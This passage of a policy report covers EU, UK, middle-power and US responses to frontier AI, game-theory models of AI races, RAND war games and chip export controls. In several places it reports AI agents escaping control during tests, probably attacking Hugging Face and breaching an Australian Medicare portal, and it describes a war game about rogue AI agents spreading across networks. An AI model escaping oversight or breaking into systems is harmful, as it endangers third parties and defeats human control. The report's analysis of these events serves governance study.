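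The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with annual sales of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

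So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits the usefulness of a duty to report.

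The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission may have trouble proving that the Act covers the escapes, because it exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and many of the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers.

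A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On this reading, officials could act only after a company's precautions had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the companies did not properly assess the risks of their internal research. If the courts accepted this argument, the Commission could demand better precautions before a model left the test environment.

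Officials also have to rely heavily on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. It moved the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. For example, a public agency that uses AI to help decide who gets welfare benefits won't have to assess the effect on people's rights until 2 December 2027.

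The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against frontier models, so it is weak evidence that Europe is giving up on frontier safety. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

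### Britain without a frontier law

The United Kingdom has a respected government body for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no law regulating the companies that develop them. At a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out part of a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute was "highly uncertain" about this, and it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

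Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes governments will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". Britain will host the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, but he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

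His domestic measures are more immediate and include £500 million for testing and cyber defence, a cabinet committee on AI, and a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He did not announce a law on frontier AI developers. Under the cyber bill as his office describes it, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its computers, but the company that built the agent would not.

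Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had proposed many of the same principles two weeks earlier, asked whether AI companies would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That doesn't settle Byrne's question, because a company can ask for regulation and still withhold evidence from inspectors, and without a law ministers can only request that evidence.

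### Investment and access in India and the Gulf

The Gulf states can offer AI companies money, land and energy. Abu Dhabi agreed in 2025 to host a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and one of its state-backed funds has invested in OpenAI. But the campus needs advanced American chips, which the US government can refuse to license for export. India offers engineers and a large market, and it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

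In November 2026, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and six other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

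India can join an American supply-chain pact and still support international regulation that Trump opposes, so signing does not necessarily mean it has chosen a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that India, South Korea and Singapore delay commitments, align with a great power on only some matters, and broker between rival sets of rules. India would find it harder to take independent positions if its access to chips came to depend on its votes.

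### What these states could withhold

| Lever | Who holds it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Mainly the Netherlands and Japan | American parts and pressure, and machines already in factories |
| Data-centre sites and energy | Gulf states and others with land and power to spare | Companies can build elsewhere, and hosts need American chips |
| Market access | Above all the EU | Companies can delay products, and Washington can retaliate |
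| Intelligence | The UK, Australia and other close American allies | The allies need American intelligence in return |
| Votes in international bodies | Nearly every state | The United States and China can ignore the result |

Chipmaking equipment looks like the most powerful of these. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government could in principle slow the growth of AI everywhere. In practice, it has kept those machines from China at the US government's urging. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), American officials expected the Netherlands to sign the San Francisco Declaration too. A Dutch embargo against American companies would also work slowly, because the machines already in Taiwan would keep making chips.

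Market access is easier to use, since a regulator can act against one company without breaking up an alliance. Its main weakness is that it affects what companies sell more than what they build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports Anton Leicht's argument that domestic rules in middle powers could never do much to restrain frontier development and are now counterproductive. Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, says in *The Awareness Gap* that these governments use their position badly because they don't realise how fast AI is advancing.

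Leicht is probably right that the EU cannot stop an American company from training a model. But the EU could make companies report accidents and pay for outside tests, which would be useful even if development didn't slow down.

### Acting together

Canada has proposed the most concrete joint body, a "technology stability board" that would test models before release. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, compares it to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Canada discussed the idea with G7 partners in September. On 3 December its AI minister was still saying governments needed to set something up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

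In September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and "enable verification". On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Carney approached Xi Jinping in November. Canada said they agreed to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

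Some joint projects need neither leader's consent. Canada and Germany are investing up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends that countries with complementary strengths work together in small groups instead of each pursuing a self-sufficiency that none of them could achieve.

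Amadori, Behrens and colleagues are much more pessimistic about what happens without an international agreement. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities will matter more than everything else combined. In its model, once AI research is largely automated, middle powers can neither catch up nor make a superpower stop on their own.

Their remaining option is what the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes for the best. The superpower must win without a devastating war, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If a government gave each of these a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of all three would be only about 34%. (The percentages are invented.)

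The researchers therefore want middle powers to sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers. Amadori and colleagues argue for starting early because there may be too little time or goodwill left to negotiate once anyone knows how powerful AI will be.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests nearly the opposite, that democracies such as Japan and the UK should help Washington and bargain for a share of the benefits while it still needs them. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but that the United States will need allies to beat China. This is easier to start than a coalition against both superpowers, but it is a version of the wager, since the allies' bargaining power may disappear once the race is over.

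Any coalition also has to expect that neither the United States nor China would yield to it. Most of its likely members depend on the United States for chips, cloud services or military protection. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Each member would also be tempted to leave and get a better deal alone.

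The modelling strengthens this objection, because a superpower that expected AI to decide everything would accept heavy trade losses to keep developing it. Pressure from a coalition might work better on a leader who already doubted that anyone could control superintelligence, because sanctions would then be one more reason to stop.

### Which levers have worked

Australia got the clearest result from a company. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to warn victims even when it had only partial information, and that it had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* links these changes to the company's effort to regain Australians' confidence. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack and to pressure in Washington,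 so Australia can take only part of the credit. Australia had no penalty to impose, so its influence came from public embarrassment and the prospect of a new law.

Companies have answered European regulators because they want access to the European market, but the Commission has not yet used its new powers to fine any of them or remove a model from sale.

None of these means of influence has visibly changed how a great power acts. Trump still rejected international regulation in November, after the UN statement and months of Canadian diplomacy. More often, Washington has influenced its partners, persuading them to help protect American supply chains. A formal European case against OpenAI and Anthropic would further strain Washington's relations with Europe, because Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

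## Does rivalry make governments accept more danger?

A government that believes advanced AI could cause a disaster might still rush to build it because it fears a rival's success more. Officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Game theorists have tried to work out when that would happen. Their models can't predict what a particular government will do, but they identify conditions that make a race more dangerous. War games and history offer some evidence of whether people behave that way.

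### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that many later ones extend. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- m is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. (The paper uses the Greek letter μ.)
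- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is hostility. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

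Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

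1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m.
2. Its own win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever it wins in a rival's place.
3. The extra chance of winning is therefore worth εse/m.
4. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe. This costs it ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost. That means se/m = 1/n, or:

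s = m/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses 1, because 1 is complete safety, the maximum. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

When hostility between teams (e) and the variation in their capability (m) are both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If hostility falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. They would also do so with hostility at 1 if m were 2, because a team gains less by reducing safety when capability varies more.

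Nobody can measure the hostility between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful. A national project that merged five American companies would reduce the number of teams, for example, but it might also make China more hostile, and the model can't be used to predict which effect would be larger.

### Knowing how close the rival is

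Better information might seem likely to make a race safer. In this model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are always the safest.

Suppose instead that everyone knows everyone's capability, that hostility is 0.5, and that the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. The second team would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.2 to it and losing only 0.15 (half of 0.3). The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.2. Overtaking would then be worth at most 0.1 to the second team, the same as losing, so the leader wins, with an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

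In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that was 0.5 ahead in the same race could choose complete safety. The danger comes from close races, and teams can respond to the closeness of a race only if they know about it.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
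|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is:

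1 / (1 + exp(−d × lead))

A state's lead is its score minus its rival's, and d measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if d is 1 and 98% if d is 20. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. Two states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they may abandon most of their precautions when they learn that they are close.

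This partly supports Sarah Kreps's argument that a fairly open race would be safer than one that is hard to observe. But whether openness makes the AI race safer depends on how decisive that race is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much of the progress in AI fits that description because it has come from training larger versions of similar models, though DeepSeek's success with far less money fits it less well.

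Their historical example shows that not knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous too. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The team's calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. The project went ahead anyway, partly because the US government didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

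A large lead doesn't always make a race safe either. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another model in which a wider gap between two states lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concentrates on the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. People who want a lead of a year or two so that America has time to be careful should therefore also worry about how hostile China is, because a desperate rival might deploy a system that it would otherwise keep in the laboratory.

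### When an unsafe win is worth little

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example of a real one. Suppose that building the weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and that a state that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. A state then gets 1 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build, and −2 if only its rival builds. Whatever its rival does, a state gets 1 more by building, so both build and each gets −1 instead of 0.

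*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but if they play only once, each sabotages the other.

AI differs from nuclear weapons if winning the race could destroy the winner. A simplified version of the Armstrong model shows why this matters. Two equally capable states each choose to be careful or to rush. A careful state never causes a disaster, but it always loses to one that rushes. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Hostility is set to 1, which means each state values only its own safe win.

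| What happens | Value to the state if rushing has a 20% chance of disaster | Value if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| It rushes alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both are careful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Only its rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

At 20%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does. At 70%, each state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or is careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead. If a disaster were certain, an unsafe win would be worthless and neither state would have any reason to rush.

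The change happens at 50% in this example, and at 25% if hostility is only 0.5. Less hostile states therefore come to prefer mutual care on evidence that is less frightening.

Governments would need different policies in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to punish cheating or make future cooperation valuable enough to protect. In a stag hunt, each mainly needs to be confident that the other is being careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If the perceived downsides are greater than the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh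 found much the same for two companies, which can race forever if the shared risk is low but not if it is high. They also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back.

The two governments also have to agree about the danger. Suppose that Washington believes the chance of disaster is 20% and Beijing believes it is 70%. Washington rushes whatever Beijing does. Beijing then has to choose between 0.15 and 0, so it rushes too, even though it expects a disaster. One complacent government is enough to start a race that the other considers mad. (The percentages are invented, but President Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax, so a large difference of opinion is quite possible.)

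### What the models leave out

Each of these models simplifies the choice that a real government faces, and some of the simplifications affect the answer.

- Safety only slows a team down. In reality, some safety work also makes a product more useful, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser has more influence on safety.
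- Each state acts as a single team. American companies choose most of their own precautions, and the government may not know what they have chosen.
- The teams can't negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce hostility by sharing technology or merging their projects, but hostility in the model never changes.
- Time doesn't run out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competition also diverts people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities, so a race reduces the labour available for safety as well as the time.

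A model's assumptions can also contain its conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other reaches 12, the security of the state that paused falls to −2. The paper concludes that rivals will reduce their efforts on alignment to the bare minimum. This is unsurprising because the formula includes no penalty for a state that loses control of its own AI.

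### How people play the race

War games put people in the position the models describe. In 2025, RAND reported on two of its "Day After AGI" exercises, which last two hours and have 10 to 16 players. A facilitator presents a crisis in two rounds, and the players recommend what the president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help.

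The players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving companies access to sensitive, even classified, data. They disagreed about how much risk to accept. Those who thought falling behind China was a bigger threat than losing control of AI wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente, or friendly understanding, with China. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

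This is roughly what we would expect from the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The players faced the same rival, but their different beliefs about the danger led them toward opposite policies.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report from the series, describes four runs of a game scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading through networks worldwide. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The delay is realistic, since in July 2026 OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If a government blamed a rival during such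 a week, it could start a conflict over an accident.

RAND has played many more of these games. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Intelligence Rising is an older game about possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran it 43 times over four years. They found that AI races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align.

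None of this shows how often real governments would race. Two Moonshots had China start a crash programme by design, so the players could only respond to one. Players in a two-hour game also don't face voters, risk their careers or receive months of secret briefings. The results come from discussions and facilitators' impressions. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers could give every group the same dangerous technology, include a foreign competitor for only half of them, and compare how much risk each half accepted.

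War games are better at showing which questions officials can't answer and which plans they lack than at comparing policies. RAND uses them to find these gaps. Smith and colleagues say they would need to run a single scenario enough times to identify trends before they could judge which policies are best.

### Have governments dropped rules because of their rivals?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that rivalry has made governments accept more danger. Under what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," a government puts off safety rules until it has an unbeatable lead, because it thinks every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight would. Its rivals reason the same way, so they all end up with fewer protections.

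Several of his American examples fit. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, describing its requirements as a threat to "American technological leadership". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

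The evidence from China is weaker. Its 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service before launch. The final version dropped that blanket requirement, along with an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". But it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and political censorship. Abiri accepts that China has loosened its rules less than America has, and notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

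Abiri thinks the sacrifice is not worth making even on its own terms, partly because leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are old, and a gap in scores is a poor measure of how many months a rival needs to catch up. Still, nobody now claims a lead long enough to justify permanent deregulation.

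It is harder to show that fear of rivals caused the deregulation. Companies dislike costly rules anyway, and China gives them a convenient argument against those rules. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, years before the race to build chatbots. Abiri himself says the argument survives because it serves companies and politicians. A president who doesn't believe AI is dangerous might oppose safety rules even if China had no AI industry.

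Governments have also kept some rules on AI, contrary to the simplest version of the argument, in which rivals compete to remove them all. Congress never enacted the ten-year ban. California and other states regulate frontier developers, China checks chatbots before the public can use them, and the EU can take a model off the market. The Trump administration itself forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

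The content of AI rules is better evidence of how rivalry affects governments than the fact that rules exist. China's rules mainly protect political control, and the American order in June was meant to keep foreigners away from a powerful model. Neither does much to weaken the country's position in the race, and keeping a model from foreigners may even strengthen it. Rules that could slow frontier development for the sake of safety have made less progress in both countries. The EU has gone further, but it has less to lose, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. This pattern is consistent with the race models, though the EU also regulates many other industries more strictly than the United States does.

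Rivalry could even lead to new rules, since competition sometimes gives rivals a reason to cooperate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. No such cartel exists, but under the proposal companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of profitable markets.

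Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a case in which rivalry probably made a government accept more danger. Scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme later said that fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. Anthrax from one of the programme's facilities, in Sverdlovsk, killed dozens of people.

### The missile gap

Governments have also taken risks to keep up with a rival that was actually behind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans believed that it was building intercontinental ballistic missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The official US intelligence estimates, now declassified, changed dramatically:

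| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | About 4 |

Satellite photographs corrected most of the error. By then the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, but it kept building and had 1,054 land-based missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union responded with a huge missile programme and overtook the United States in land-based missiles around 1970. The mistaken estimate was only part of the reason for the American buildup, since the US Air Force and defence companies wanted the missiles anyway.

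Fear of a surprise attack also made Washington accept a risk of nuclear accidents. The Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that Soviet missiles could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

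After learning the truth, the US government announced publicly in October 1961 that it was well ahead. That reassured Americans but embarrassed Moscow, and some historians think it helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Transparency may not calm an AI race, because the same information can reassure the country that is ahead and frighten its rival.

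An AI gap would be easier to imagine and harder to disprove, because no satellite can photograph the purpose of a training run.

### Putting probabilities on what states will do

People who predict how governments will behave in an AI race rarely give probabilities. Abiri writes that deregulation "guarantees" that countries will deploy AGI they can't control, a claim far more certain than his evidence allows. Aschenbrenner at least gave a date for a government AGI project.

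Delaney's estimates about sabotage are more useful, because they cover whether a government backs down or accepts more danger. If the United States leads, his figures imply a 42% chance that China fears being left almost powerless and seriously delays the American project through sabotage or attack. They also imply about a 17% chance that China does this and the United States carries on despite the risk of a world war.

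Small changes to his estimates matter. If the chance that Washington backs down were 40% instead of 60%, the 17% would become 25%. The missile gap showed that a government can be wrong about its rival by a factor of 40, which is a reason to be especially careful about guessing what China will expect.

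## Do export controls on AI chips work?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting sales of the chips that train and run advanced AI. People who argue about whether these controls work often disagree about what they are for. Anthropic wants tighter controls to protect an American lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them partly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

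### Why Washington withholds chips

US officials have given three main reasons:

- Military denial: when the Commerce Department announced the first broad controls, it said they would make it harder for China to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).
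- A lead: Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) quotes the speech.
- Bargaining power: in the same speech, Sullivan called export controls "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. A government can also offer to lift them in return for something it wants.

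These aims conflict. The government can't use chips as a bargaining tool unless it is willing to sell some, which gives up part of the lead. Denying chips to a military is also much harder than keeping a lead, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand chips, while a national lead depends on hundreds of thousands or millions.

### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

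TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. A seller therefore can't make a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

A company must apply for a licence to export a chip above the relevant threshold. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will almost always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it might agree. Officials can then visit the buyer for an end-use check, to see where the chips are and how they are being used. If a foreign government keeps blocking such visits, BIS can put the buyer on its Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Firms on that list need a licence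 for American goods and seldom get one. The controls also cover chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so Washington can restrict chips made in Taiwan.

### From the first controls to the H200

The 2022 rule had a large gap because it covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore began selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

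BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It stopped using link speed as a test and added a measure of performance relative to chip size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers could get chips through intermediaries.

In December 2024 BIS turned to limiting China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted more chipmaking equipment and added more than 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to supply their processors with data. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying both China's advanced AI and its chip industry,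 which is much broader than keeping the technology from China's military.

The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

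Trump's policy on sales to China was less consistent. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025, after Nvidia had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let it sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The formal rule followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so it stayed under the presumption of denial. Exporters had to check their customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and keep sales to China below half of their American sales.

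BIS justified this relaxation by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which was also the reason for the original restrictions. Nvidia argues that relaxing them serves this goal. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive says America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own.

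### Licences for 880,000 chips

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that revealed the scale of the approvals. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

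If Tencent's chips were all H200s running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in less than three weeks. Selling Tencent this much computing power is hard to reconcile with keeping as large a lead as possible, or with denying chips to the Chinese military.

But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The Chinese government was also limiting imports, as Chan observed, so it may have kept more American chips out of China in the first half of 2026 than the American government did.

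### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can train a model without owning any chips by renting remote access to chips in another country. BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover this service.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to Quartz (2026), after the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence for Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that such subsidiaries did need one. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the requirement dated from 2023, so any such purchases made without a licence might already have been illegal.

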